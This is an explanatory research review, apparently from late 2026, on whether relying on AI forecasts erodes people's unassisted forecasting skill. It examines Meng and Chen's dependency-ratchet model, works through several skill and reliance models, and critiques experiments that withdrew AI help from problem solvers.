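# Laboratory tests of the cognitive dependency ratchet in AI-assisted forecasting

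## What the dependency ratchet claims about forecasters

The cognitive dependency ratchet is the hypothesis that someone who relies on an AI's forecasts gets worse at forecasting alone, relies on the AI more as a result, and does not easily get back to where they began. The name comes from Meng and Chen's *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), a preprint on financial markets, but the idea could apply to anyone who makes forecasts.

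A hypothetical analyst in a forecasting tournament is asked whether any American state will restrict the building of data centres before September. Her first guess is 40%. She then consults an AI system, which returns 70% and a page of precedents she had never heard of, and she enters 60%. She does this on every question. After a few months the AI's numbers have mostly done better than her first guesses, so she stops making them. She reads the AI's answer and shifts it by a point or two. Then her employer cancels the subscription while thirty of her questions are still open. She has to find the precedents herself, decide which of them matter, and settle on a number. If the dependency ratchet hypothesis is right, she will do this worse than she did before she had the AI, and the experience will make her rely on it more when she gets it back.

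### How to score a forecaster

The analyst produces a probability forecast, a number between 0% and 100% for how likely an event is to happen by a given date. A single forecast can rarely be proved wrong, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many questions and a scoring rule.

The usual scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not, and someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. Some leaderboards now report a rescaled version, the Brier Index, which leaves the rankings unchanged. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, 50% on this index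 matches answering 0.5 to every question, and 100% is perfect foresight.

The ratchet concerns unassisted accuracy, meaning how well a person forecasts with no AI available. The analyst's tournament record is a poor guide to it, because a person who relies more on AI can climb a leaderboard while their unassisted accuracy falls. While she had the subscription, her published Brier score was probably improving, because the AI was the better forecaster and contributed more and more to each forecast. Her reliance, the weight she gives the AI's forecast against her own, was about two-thirds on the data-centre question, since she moved 20 of the 30 points from her guess to the AI's. By the time she had stopped making first guesses, it was close to 1.

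### The four steps, and where they come from

Meng and Chen were writing about fund managers. Their paper is a theory of how the spread of AI among institutional investors could make markets fragile, and cognitive dependency is one of its three parts. The others are that AI systems tend to make the same errors at the same time, and that their predictions push around the prices they are predicting. Dependency is there to explain why the market would find it hard to leave such a state. In the model, if human skill never declined, easing the pressure on managers to follow the crowd would bring back the old mix of strategies. The ratchet itself has four steps:

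1. The AI seems highly accurate, so reliance on it rises.
2. Higher reliance lowers human skill.
3. Lower skill widens the apparent gap between the AI and the person.
4. The wider gap raises reliance again.

Two of the forces that drive this loop in markets are weak or missing for the analyst. If enough funds buy on the same AI signal, the price goes up and the signal looks correct, which Meng and Chen call the competence illusion. An AI's 70% forecast that a state legislature will restrict data centres doesn't make the legislature more likely to do so. Fund managers also face career risk. A manager who departs from what other managers do and then underperforms may lose the job, so each manager's reliance on AI drifts towards the average. A lone forecaster in a laboratory has no such peers. Only the AI's better record still encourages reliance, so a laboratory version of the ratchet is weaker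 than the one in the paper. If people got caught in the loop even so, that would be worrying for trading floors, where the other two forces also operate, but a null result would not rule out the ratchet among fund managers.

The two settings are close in practice. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts, and a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic says some of its customers already use them in trading decisions.

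The preprint offers less evidence for the loop than its 99.5 million portfolio holdings might suggest. Its model assumes that reliance lowers skill, and the paper supports this assumption by citing older research on forgetting and on pilots who fly with automation. The paper's own data show that large managers' portfolios became somewhat more alike after 2016, and that an index of AI-reliant language in investment advisers' disclosures rises with the number of years an adviser has used AI. Neither series measures how well anyone forecasts without the AI.

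Meng and Chen acknowledge that their result on irreversibility requires real erosion of skill, and that rational delegation, in which people sensibly spend their attention elsewhere, could produce the same behaviour. Suppose the analyst stopped following state politics because the AI was following it for her. On the morning after the cancellation, her forecasts are bad because she is months behind on the news. A week of reading fixes that. She never lost the ability to weigh precedents, so this isn't skill loss. They suggest measuring how fast human accuracy recovers when an AI suddenly becomes unavailable, and they list laboratory experiments on the ratchet as a direction for future research.

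### Three claims that can come apart

For testing, the hypothesis can be split into three claims: that forecasters' unassisted accuracy falls as their reliance on AI grows, that this fall increases their reliance, and that the fall is slow or impossible to reverse. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

It is quite plausible that a forecaster's accuracy could fall without affecting her reliance on the AI, because the third step of the loop depends on the *apparent* gap, which somebody has to notice. An analyst who has stopped making first guesses has nothing to compare with the AI's answers, so her skill could drop by half without her noticing until the subscription ended. Heavy reliance might therefore stall the ratchet by hiding the decline that is meant to drive it. Conversely, a person whose skill is intact might lose confidence after months of watching the AI do better,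 and hand over more for that reason alone.

Reliance on the AI can rise even when forecasters lose no skill. Under Meng and Chen's rule for reliance (the equations come in the next section), it rises in every period in which the AI looks more accurate than the person, leaving aside the influence of peers. An AI that improves every few months would raise the reliance of a forecaster whose own ability never changed. Rising reliance is therefore weak evidence for a ratchet. The claim about feedback requires that people rely on the AI more *because* their own accuracy fell.

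The preprint contains a strong and a mild version of the claim about recovery. Under one of its two rules for skill, a person who stops using the AI stays at the lower skill level permanently. Under the other, new independent practice slowly rebuilds the lost skill. In the preprint's simulation of 500 institutions, moving into the AI-dominated state takes about 8 simulated years, and moving out takes more than 15. These durations follow from the simulation's settings, not from measurements of real managers.

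The claim about recovery also covers two different things: skill that is slow to return, and behaviour that does not return when circumstances do, which is called hysteresis. For fund managers, hysteresis means that career pressure must drop below the level at which they first switched to AI before they will switch back. For the analyst, it would mean roughly that if the AI declined to its quality in her first month, she would still give its forecasts nine-tenths of the weight, although she gave them only two-thirds in that month.

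A ratchet requires all three claims to be true. A fall in accuracy alone is ordinary loss of practice, a familiar concern with automation, and would cause little alarm if a few weeks of forecasting without AI repaired it. If the fall also feeds on itself and resists repair, those few weeks of practice are no longer enough by the time anyone notices the problem.

### Skill loss and missed learning

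The analyst was already a competent forecaster when she got the AI, but many people will not be, and the worry about them is different.

Skill loss is a fall in a person's unassisted accuracy below their own earlier level. Missed learning is a smaller gain than the person would have made by practising without the AI. In a hypothetical example, a veteran's unassisted Brier score worsens from 0.17 to 0.20 after a year of relying on an AI, a skill loss of 0.03. A newcomer starts at 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, and would have reached 0.20 after a year of practising alone. Relying on the AI, she reaches only 0.23 unassisted. She has improved by 0.02, so she has no skill loss, but she has missed 0.03 of learning.

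At the end of the year, each of them is 0.03 behind a similar person who never had the AI, so only a test taken before the AI arrives can distinguish the two cases. The difference matters because the ratchet's second step is a loss of skill. If the AI's quality is constant, the gap between the newcomer and the AI has narrowed over the year, so a widening gap cannot be what increases her reliance. "Recovery" also means little for her, because she has no earlier level to return to. She needs to learn forecasting for the first time, which may take longer than refreshing a stale skill.

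Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) raise both worries in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper on the people who supervise AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little direct human involvement). They cite research on the atrophy of existing skills, and they warn separately that people who use AI while learning a task may never build the foundations that expertise requires. Their paper reviews other researchers' work and does not deal specifically with forecasting, so it leaves open how large either effect would be for forecasters. A later section covers experiments that take AI help away from people solving problems, which come closer to measuring the size of these effects.

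### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

Whether the analyst's habit of copying the AI is a weakness depends a good deal on how well she forecasts compared with it. The evidence on that comparison changed quickly in 2026.

Researchers usually compare AI forecasters with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions drawn from prediction markets and similar platforms. These questions often concern one-off events that require judgement, whereas the benchmark's other questions come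 from regular data series and suit machines better.

The institute itself points out a weakness in the comparison. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has relied on statistical extrapolation since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues forcefully that data from two years ago can't stand in for people forecasting today. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer.

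Live contests avoid this problem. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that AIs also took second and fifth place. The winning bot's developer spent under 150 hours on it. However, the cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions reach only about four months ahead.

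The most direct and most recent comparison is *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, which set ten professional forecasters from Metaculus against a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is effectively a tie given the variation between questions (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The choice of bots also matters a lot, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

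Even these human scores may overstate what people can do alone. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, an August essay in the newsletter Telling the Future, notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. A human result from a 2026 tournament may therefore not measure unassisted accuracy.

A good AI system is probably a better forecaster than most people, so copying it is a sound way for them to get a good score. Copying the market price would also have helped many entrants on ForecastBench, where they see the current price along with each market question. Dominus (2026), in a forum post with figures from 11 August, counted 442 entrants that had done worse than that price, and none that had beaten it once the analysis allowed for the number of entrants tested.

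In a made-up example, the analyst scores 0.20 alone, the AI scores 0.16, and a year of copying would worsen her unassisted score to 0.23. Even at that worse score, copying the AI whenever it is available gives her a better average than never using it, as long as it is available for more than three questions in seven. She could therefore lose real skill, rely on the AI more because of it, and still have chosen well.

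The calculation leaves out questions on which the AI is weak and the forecaster would need to notice the weakness. Conditional forecasts (if one party wins the election, how likely is a stock market crash?) may be one such kind. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers in the field still judged AI systems worse at these than top superforecasters, and would not guess how they compared with an average smart person. The calculation also leaves out other forecasters. When many of them copy the same system, their errors become correlated, and they lose the independent judgement that might have exposed a mistake.

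## A mathematical model of skill loss and recovery

How skill responds to practice determines whether the analyst will ever again forecast as well as she once did. Under one of Meng and Chen's two rules for skill, the loss is permanent, and under the other she regains skill at the same rate she lost it.

Both rules are about the size of a person's errors. Suppose someone forecasts the earnings of a hundred companies and is too high about as often as she is too low. The variance of her errors is their average squared size. Her precision, q, is one divided by that variance, so doubling the variance halves q. The Brier score also averages squared errors, but it also depends on chance in whether each event happens, so doubling the variance would not double the score.

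### The rule for reliance

Reliance, written d and running from 0 to 1, changes each period in Meng and Chen's model as follows:

d(t+1) = d(t) + δ × [AI's perceived accuracy − person's perceived accuracy] + γ × [peers' average reliance − d(t)]

Here δ is how strongly a person reacts to the accuracy gap, and γ is how strongly her peers' reliance affects her own. For example, if a manager's reliance d is 0.7, her peers average 0.5, and the AI seems 0.04 more accurate than she is, then with δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 the gap adds 0.02 to her reliance and her peers' influence subtracts 0.02, so she stays at 0.7. Peers who relied on the AI more than she does would increase her reliance.

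The parameter γ represents career risk and is larger when the career consequences are more severe. The penalty for differing from the average grows with the square of a manager's distance from it, multiplied by her chance of underperforming the others.

For a lone forecaster the last term drops out, and her reliance stops rising only when her skill matches the AI's or she reaches d = 1. Someone who wanted the smallest errors would stop sooner. If her errors are independent of the AI's, the best weight on the AI is the AI's share of their combined precision. That weight is two-thirds when the AI's precision is 2 and hers is 1, and it rises to about 0.85 if hers drops to 0.36. Some extra reliance after a loss of skill is therefore reasonable, but Meng and Chen's rule keeps increasing her reliance beyond the best weight.

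### Two rules for skill

The short rule multiplies the variance of the person's errors each period:

variance(t+1) = variance(t) × [1 + κ × d(t)]

The atrophy rate κ is positive. With κ = 0.02 and full reliance, the variance grows by 2% a period. If the person stops using the AI, d is 0 and the variance stays the same. The equation has no term that can reduce the variance, so the short rule assumes that skill loss is permanent. A proof of irreversibility that starts from this rule is therefore not evidence that real people fail to recover.

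The second rule has a mechanism behind it. Meng and Chen imagine a manager who divides her attention between the AI and her own monitoring of the market. Each observation she makes for herself adds a little precision, while the precision she built up earlier wears away. With f for the forgetting rate and g for the gain from one period of full practice, this gives:

q(t+1) = (1 − f) × q(t) + g × [1 − d(t)]

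They call this the Bayesian version because the manager uses Bayes' rule to combine new observations with old ones. Unlike the short rule, it has a term for practice, which makes recovery possible.

How fast is the recovery? Hold reliance fixed at some d. Precision stops changing when each period's forgetting equals each period's gain, which happens at

q* = (g / f) × (1 − d)

Subtracting q* from both sides of the Bayesian rule leaves

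q(t+1) − q* = (1 − f) × [q(t) − q*]

So precision closes the same fraction f of its distance to q* every period, whether it is falling or rising. The gain from practice, g, affects how good a fully practised person becomes but not how quickly she gets there.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026), a study of how firms deploy AI, takes its skill equation from an earlier model by Caosun and Aral. The equation is the Bayesian rule in continuous time. A worker's skill moves towards a level proportional to the share of work she does without AI, and a single rate governs both its loss and recovery.

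Meng and Chen present the short rule as an approximation to the Bayesian one, valid when each period's new observations add little to the precision a manager already has, but that condition isn't enough. If the practice term is small enough to ignore, precision falls by the fraction f every period, even for people who never use the AI. The short rule's dependence on reliance follows only if the manager is also at the ceiling of full practice, where g = f × q. There the Bayesian rule multiplies her precision by (1 − f × d), which is nearly the same as the short rule. The short rule therefore describes the start of the decline quite well, but it becomes less accurate as she drops below her ceiling, because it omits the practice that would restore her precision.

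### Fifty periods with the AI and fifty without

An example shows how much the results of the two rules differ. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the preprint. Suppose f = g = 0.02, so that a fully practised person has a precision of 1, and the analyst starts at that level. If each period is a week, she copies the AI for about a year and then works without it for about a year.

After 50 periods of full reliance on the AI, the forecaster's precision has fallen to 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.364, and her error variance has risen from 1 to 2.75. She then forecasts alone for 50 periods. The gap between her precision and the ceiling of 1 shrinks from 0.636 to 0.636 × 0.364 = 0.232, so her precision rises to 0.768 and her variance falls to 1.30. This reverses about 83% of the 1.75 increase in variance.

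| Error variance | Short rule | Bayesian rule |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After 50 periods of full reliance | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| After 50 further periods without the AI | 2.75 | 1.30 |
| After 100 further periods without the AI | 2.75 | 1.09 |

The short-rule column uses κ = f / (1 − f) = 0.0204, the value Meng and Chen derive for that rule. The two rules give exactly the same decline, so an experimenter who measured only the decline could not tell them apart.

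Measured recovery also depends on the scale. The analyst has regained 83% of her loss when it is measured by variance, but only 64% when it is measured by precision. A researcher who wants to call recovery fast or slow should choose the scale beforehand.

Even under the Bayesian rule, the analyst needs about 150 periods to regain 95% of her lost precision, three times as long as she spent copying. Recovery is slow in this sense because each period closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. The decline follows the same pattern, so if she went on copying, she would take about 150 periods to lose 95% of her original precision.

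The rules also make different predictions for light users, which may matter more in practice. If someone always gives the AI a weight of 0.1, her variance levels off at 1.11 under the Bayesian rule, a loss she might never notice. Under the short rule, her variance grows without limit, and after 500 periods she forecasts about as badly as the analyst did after 50 periods of pure copying.

### What the claim of slow recovery rests on

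Meng and Chen claim that recovery is slower than decline in the Bayesian version. They give a recovery time proportional to q/g times the logarithm of the damage (the final variance divided by the initial variance), and describe this as an intrinsic asymmetry. For a fully practised manager, q/g equals 1/f, so the recovery time is proportional to 1/f times that logarithm. Under full reliance, the damage also takes roughly 1/f times the same logarithm to develop. Because the recovery formula omits its constant of proportionality, it can't show that recovery takes longer than decline.

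Meng and Chen's general theorem on irreversibility also assumes that a person's errors never shrink while she relies on the AI at all, and that they grow if skill atrophies. The Bayesian skill rule they offer as the theorem's foundation breaks this assumption. With f = g = 0.02, a newcomer who starts at a precision of 0.5 and gives the AI a weight of 0.4 is heading for a precision of 0.6, and reaches 0.56 after 50 periods. Her errors shrink while she uses the AI, so the theorem doesn't apply to her. She would have reached 0.82 working alone, so her missed learning is large, but she has no skill loss.

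The simulation uses κ = 0.02, a value the preprint attributes to the cognitive literature, and runs for 5,040 periods to represent about 20 years, so a period is roughly one trading day. If the short rule operates every period, a manager with d = 0.5 (about the average in the simulation) doubles her error variance in 70 trading days, which is hard to believe of an experienced fund manager. The preprint is also inconsistent about how much skill people lose. In one passage, the typical size of human errors falls to a floor of 0.01, which in the preprint's notation would make people nearly perfect, but in a table the same quantity rises about sixfold.

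Recovery is slow in the preprint's model because the equation leaves out practice. When practice is added, skill in the model returns about as fast as it was lost, though this does not show that people recover quickly.

### Two ways to get a ratchet

The Bayesian rule can still produce a ratchet, but only if the model also assumes that relearning is slower than forgetting or that people do not stop using the aid.

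The first is easy to add. If the analyst still forgets at 2% a period but closes only 0.5% of the gap in each period of practice, her variance after her 50 periods alone is 1.98, and only 44% of the damage is gone.

In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), relearning is slow because learning depends on the skill a person still has. Someone with almost no skill left learns almost nothing from practice, and the paper concludes that even removing the AI completely cannot restore her capability. Strictly, this is true only if her capability is exactly zero. In the model, any positive capability grows once a person works without AI, although recovery is slow when little skill remains.

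There is also reason to expect fast relearning. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), another mathematical model of tool use, distinguishes between how easily a person can retrieve a skill and how much of it remains in memory. If disuse mostly harms retrieval, the person can recover the skill once the tool is gone, provided they haven't gone too long without using the skill. The paper bases its estimate of decay on a meta-analysis with 189 data points from 53 studies of unused skills, but this evidence doesn't cover recovery, which matters just as much to a ratchet.

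The second route needs no difference between the two rates. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who adjusts her reliance as she sees how well she and the AI perform. Write s for her skill and a for the AI's, both between 0 and 1, and let d be the share of tasks she delegates. Then:

rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − d)(1 − s) − Δ × d × s]

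rate of change of d = v × d(1 − d) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, practice raises skill towards 1 and delegation lowers it towards 0, where Δ is the strength of the decay. In the second, (1 − s)² is the learner's expected loss on a task and (1 − a)² is the AI's, so she delegates more whenever the AI does better than she does. v is the speed of that adjustment.

If someone else fixes the share of tasks the learner delegates, her skill has one stable level. With Δ = 2 and a third of tasks delegated, she ends up at s = 0.5 from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. If she chooses how much to delegate and the AI's skill is also 0.5, that level becomes a tipping point. From one side she drifts to full skill and no delegation, and from the other to no skill and full delegation. Huang and Vishnoi prove that these two stable outcomes exist for any AI skill strictly between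 0 and 1, and that a better AI enlarges the set of starting points that lead to no skill. They do not fit the model to data on human learning, so the model can show that a trap is possible but not how likely one is.

The Bayesian rule behaves in much the same way. Suppose the analyst knows her own record and the AI's, and uses whichever forecaster has the better one. She starts with a precision of 1 and the AI has 0.8, so she works alone. Then a new version of the AI comes out with a precision of 1.5. She copies it for 50 periods, and her own precision falls to 0.36. The company withdraws the new version and brings back the old one. She used to ignore the old version, but its precision of 0.8 is now more than twice hers, so she keeps copying.

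This is hysteresis, and it occurs even though forgetting and relearning happen at the same rate. Had the better version lasted 11 periods, she would still have been slightly better than the old one and would have gone back to her own work. After 12 periods, she would keep using the AI even when the old version returned. Taking the AI away for the next 50 periods would not change this, because she would recover only to 0.77 and start using it again. After 58 periods without it, she would be better than the AI and would not go back to it. A later section discusses an experiment that raises and lowers the AI's accuracy to look for this pattern.

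The trap exists only if the AI is worse than the analyst at her best and better than the analyst out of practice. If the AI's precision stayed above 1, she would copy it regardless of her history and would have no earlier behaviour to return to. The near-tie between professional forecasters and the best bots in summer 2026 suggests that AI may be close to the upper limit of this range for experts and is already past it for many other people. For those other people, the model predicts permanent reliance without any ratchet.

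### What changes when people copy each other

Groups can get stuck in a similar way. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who either work alone or use AI, and who occasionally imitate somebody who seems to be doing better. Their skill follows the Bayesian rule in continuous time, rising towards 1 with practice and falling towards 0 with AI use. The payoff from working alone equals the person's skill, while the payoff from using AI is a fixed amount b.

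AI spreads through a population of experts only if b is above 1, meaning that AI outperforms expert work. Returning to independent work is harder, because once everyone has lost their skill, the first person to stop using AI is very bad at the job. She improves with practice, but nobody wants to copy her at first, and she may give up. The population recovers only if such a person persuades, on average, more than one other to follow her before she goes back to AI. With Lambiotte's default settings, this requires b to fall below 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, the population can stay in either state, even though people learn and forget at the same rate.

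Lambiotte finds that the threshold for return depends on how fast people relearn, but not on how fast they forget. Doubling the rate of relearning raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. In a population that has used AI for long enough, everyone has lost their skill, so how quickly they lost it no longer matters. But in Meng and Chen's model, the gap between entry and exit widens as skill atrophies faster. Their short rule leaves out relearning, so atrophy is the only rate of skill change that can affect the gap. If Lambiotte is right, an experiment that measures only the decline in skill misses the rate of relearning, which matters most for return.

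How long people stick with one way of working also matters. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), a closely related model, compares this time with the half-life of an unpractised skill, and notes that researchers could measure the two separately. In the analyst's example, the half-life is about 34 periods. If people switch between working alone and using AI every few periods, their skill barely changes before they switch back, and researchers can infer little about it from their current habits.

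These results do not apply directly to a forecaster working alone in a laboratory, because she has nobody to imitate. The Huang and Vishnoi model is the better guide to her case.

### A coevolution model with one stable state

A model can also produce a sudden collapse without anyone deciding how much to rely on AI. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, start from equations that psychologists use to study ageing. One variable, X, is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The other, Y, is crystallised intelligence, the knowledge a person has accumulated. Each supports the other:

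rate of change of X = μₓ + bₓ × X + cₓ × Y

rate of change of Y = μᵧ + bᵧ × Y + cᵧ × X

The μ terms are constant inputs. The b terms are negative and reduce each ability in proportion to its level, and the c terms represent the support each ability gets from the other. Without AI, the model has one stable state, at about X = 88 and Y = 105 on a scale like an IQ test's.

In the model, AI changes the four coefficients. Each change equals a chosen maximum multiplied by R⁴/(R⁴ + 1), where R is the AI's capability divided by a combined score for the person. The change is tiny when the AI is much weaker than the person and close to its maximum when the AI is much stronger. The AI's capability rises quickly to a ceiling that depends partly on human ability and partly on K₀, a separate quantity representing technical progress.

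Jolakoski and colleagues then suppose that AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, for instance because people stop thinking hard while they learn. If this effect is strong enough and K₀ is between 8.84 and 11.98, the equations have two resting points with positive scores. One is stable, and the other is a saddle, which most disturbances push the person away from. The two points meet at K₀ = 11.98, and above that value there is no resting point with positive knowledge. This model therefore goes from one stable state to none, whereas the Huang and Vishnoi model has two.

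The collapse appears only if the maximum AI effect is at least 1.23 times the original contribution of reasoning to knowledge. This is a strong assumption, because AI at full strength would have to make reasoning reduce what a person knows. The researchers vary this number rather than estimating it, and with other choices AI raises both abilities.

Recovery becomes extremely slow near the point of collapse. The time a person needs to recover from a small disturbance grows from 28 years when K₀ is 2 below the critical value to 431 years when it is 0.005 below. This slow recovery differs in kind from Meng and Chen's because it comes from two abilities that no longer support each other well enough.

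The model has no equivalent of d. It doesn't include people comparing themselves with the AI and deciding to rely on it more, so it cannot show whether losing skill increases reliance. It is therefore a model of skill decline that is only loosely related to the dependency ratchet.

### Lost skill or stale information

Meng and Chen acknowledge rational delegation as a rival explanation, and it is already present in their Bayesian rule. In that rule, precision builds up from observations of the market, and old observations lose value. The equation therefore describes outdated market information just as well as it describes a fading ability.

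Up-to-date information and skill should recover at different speeds. Suppose, for illustration, that information goes stale and gets refreshed at 30% a week, while skill fades and returns at 2% a week. After four weeks without the AI, a forecaster has closed 76% of the gap caused by stale information but only 8% of the gap caused by lost skill. Someone with both problems would improve quickly at first and then very slowly. A single test on the morning after the AI disappears would mix the two effects, so Meng and Chen's suggestion to measure the speed of recovery is a good one.

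Speed of recovery isn't a perfect test, since some information takes months to rebuild. A forecaster who has lost touch with her contacts in a state legislature can't fix that with a week of reading. Institutions can also become locked into using AI for reasons unrelated to anyone's ability. Meng and Chen note that their argument for hysteresis applies to anything that makes the human alternative worse over time, including reorganisation. A fund that dismissed its analysts when it bought the AI would find it hard to return to human forecasting, even if those analysts had kept their skills.

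Delegation can also be rational and erode skill at the same time. *The Capability Transfer* models a decision-maker who chooses how much AI to use to maximise output over time, knowing that the worker's skill will decline. The model discounts future output at a rate of 0.33 for a manager with a three-year horizon and 0.10 for the worker. The manager therefore gives less weight to skill the worker will need later, and may rationally accept its loss. Evidence that people had good reasons to hand work to an AI would not show that they kept the ability to do it themselves.

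## Experiments that remove AI help from problem solvers

The most direct way to test whether an AI lowers people's unassisted accuracy is to give it to some people, take it away, and compare them with people who never had it. The skilling effect is the difference in unassisted accuracy between the two groups just after the removal, and it is negative if the people who had the AI do worse. Several teams have run such experiments on fractions, reading passages, logic puzzles, school mathematics, computer code and lung scans, but not on forecasting questions.

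A negative skilling effect may occur because people who had the AI lost skill, missed practice that the other group got, or kept their skill but became less willing to try. Only a loss of skill fits the second step of the ratchet.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with online participants in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems in about 13 minutes, and 191 of them, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend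 on how many they got right.

The table gives the results for the last three problems in each experiment. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' average solve rates, divided by the typical spread between individuals.

| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control | Cohen's d for solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.11 | −0.42 |
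| 2: fractions | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.19 |
| 3: reading | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.42 |

The researchers themselves point out a serious flaw in the first result. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could meet the second requirement by copying. As a result, the control group lost 41 of its 163 members and the AI group only 6 of 191. The exclusions probably removed most of the people who were bad at fractions from the control group but not from the AI group.

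Suppose that everyone the researchers dropped would have solved none of the last three problems. By a rough calculation, putting them back would bring both groups to a solve rate of 0.55, closing the gap. That assumption is extreme, but a milder version would still remove much of the effect.

Experiment 2 fixed this with a larger sample of 667 people. Everyone first did three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers excluded people based on that pretest and the attention check, losing 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the pretest. It disappeared before the last three problems, as GPT-5 did for the AI group, so both groups lost something partway through the task.

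With these changes, the gap in solve rates shrank from 0.16 to 0.06, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.239). The second estimate is safer because the same rule selected both groups, based on a test that nobody could pass by copying. A gap of 0.06 on three problems means one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people. The 95% confidence interval for d runs from −0.36 to −0.03, so the true effect could be close to zero.

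Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only people who had solved all three pretest problems. The gap was about the same (0.78 against 0.85), but the numbers of people they report excluding and keeping do not add up.

Even the second estimate may be a little too large. The instructions urged the control group, but not the AI group, to use pen and paper and to take their time. Some of the control group's advantage on the last three problems may have come from using pen and paper. One of those problems was also repeated from the practice set, so the test partly measures whether people remember a problem that the control group had worked through by hand.

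### Lower skill or less effort

The slow atrophy that Meng and Chen describe is unlikely to have caused the gap. The analyst in the last section's example lost 2% of her precision a week, and at that rate ten minutes of copying would do no measurable harm.

Missed learning is more plausible, because the control group had solved about a dozen problems by hand and had seen the correct solution after each mistake. Skill loss is hard to establish from these data. Participants who mainly asked GPT-5 for answers scored 0.10 below their own pretest scores, but the pretest consisted of one-step problems, while two of the last three problems took several steps.

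Reduced effort probably explains some of the shortfall too. The researchers marked skipped problems as wrong, though someone who skips a problem may be able to solve it. In each experiment, the AI group's extra skipping was about half as large as its shortfall in solving. With no money at stake, a person who has just had ten minutes of instant answers has little reason to work through a long fraction by hand.

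In the reading experiment, the AI group also did worse than the control group once the help was removed. GPT-5 helped the AI group with five passages of the kind found in American college entrance tests, and both groups then answered questions on three more passages alone. The shortfall was about twice as large as in Experiment 2, but the estimate is imprecise because only 168 people were left in the analysis. Five multiple-choice questions can hardly improve an adult's reading, so the control group can have learned little that the AI group didn't. The AI group was also much more likely to skip questions, which here included answering in under five seconds.

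Liu and colleagues suggest that getting instant answers from AI changes people's sense of how long a problem should take. Working alone then feels harder, so people are more tempted to give the next problem to the AI. This would also be a ratchet, but it would reduce people's motivation to work alone and leave their ability intact. Better incentives might stop it quickly, but would do little for a forecaster who no longer knows how to weigh precedents.

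### Puzzles with a price on help

Paying people for correct answers gives them more reason to try. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) paid participants 15 to 18 cents for each logic puzzle they solved correctly. Each puzzle gave five clues that fixed the order of six objects. Participants worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could ask for AI help, then alone again for about 8 minutes.

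The help came from a simulated AI that revealed the correct position of one object per request and was never wrong. The researchers randomly assigned the deduction for each request, so 43 people lost 0.1 points and 39 lost 0.18. Another 42 people had no help. Varying the deduction can change how often people ask for help without ordering anyone to use the AI.

In the final phase, the three groups were equally accurate (p = 0.91), but the people who had had cheap help were slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for the group without AI and 87 for the group with expensive help. One possible reason is that people who had solved more of the puzzles themselves were more likely to notice that markings on some objects hinted at their position.

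Every group got faster or more accurate over the hour, so at most the experiment found that some people learned less than they could have. The group without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute and the cheap-help group by 1.32. If this difference is real, cheap help reduced people's improvement by about a third.

The effect may not be real. Wu and colleagues used a one-sided test at the 10% level, meaning that they looked only for a difference in the predicted direction and accepted a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm. A conventional two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.20. The effect of price on reliance, on which the design depends, is uncertain for the same reason. People made an average of 6.67 requests at the low price and 3.33 at the high one, but a two-sided test of that difference would give a p-value of about 0.14. Of the 82 people who could ask for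 help, 33 never did, which makes any effect harder to detect.

The evidence for slower times is stronger, with a p-value of 0.01 compared with the group without AI. Speed matters less than accuracy for forecasters because a question usually stays open for weeks, so taking a fifth longer to reach an equally good forecast would matter little.

The experiment also illustrates why assisted scores poorly predict unassisted accuracy. When the researchers predicted final performance from middle-phase performance, their predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for those who had not.

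### Learning new material with an AI

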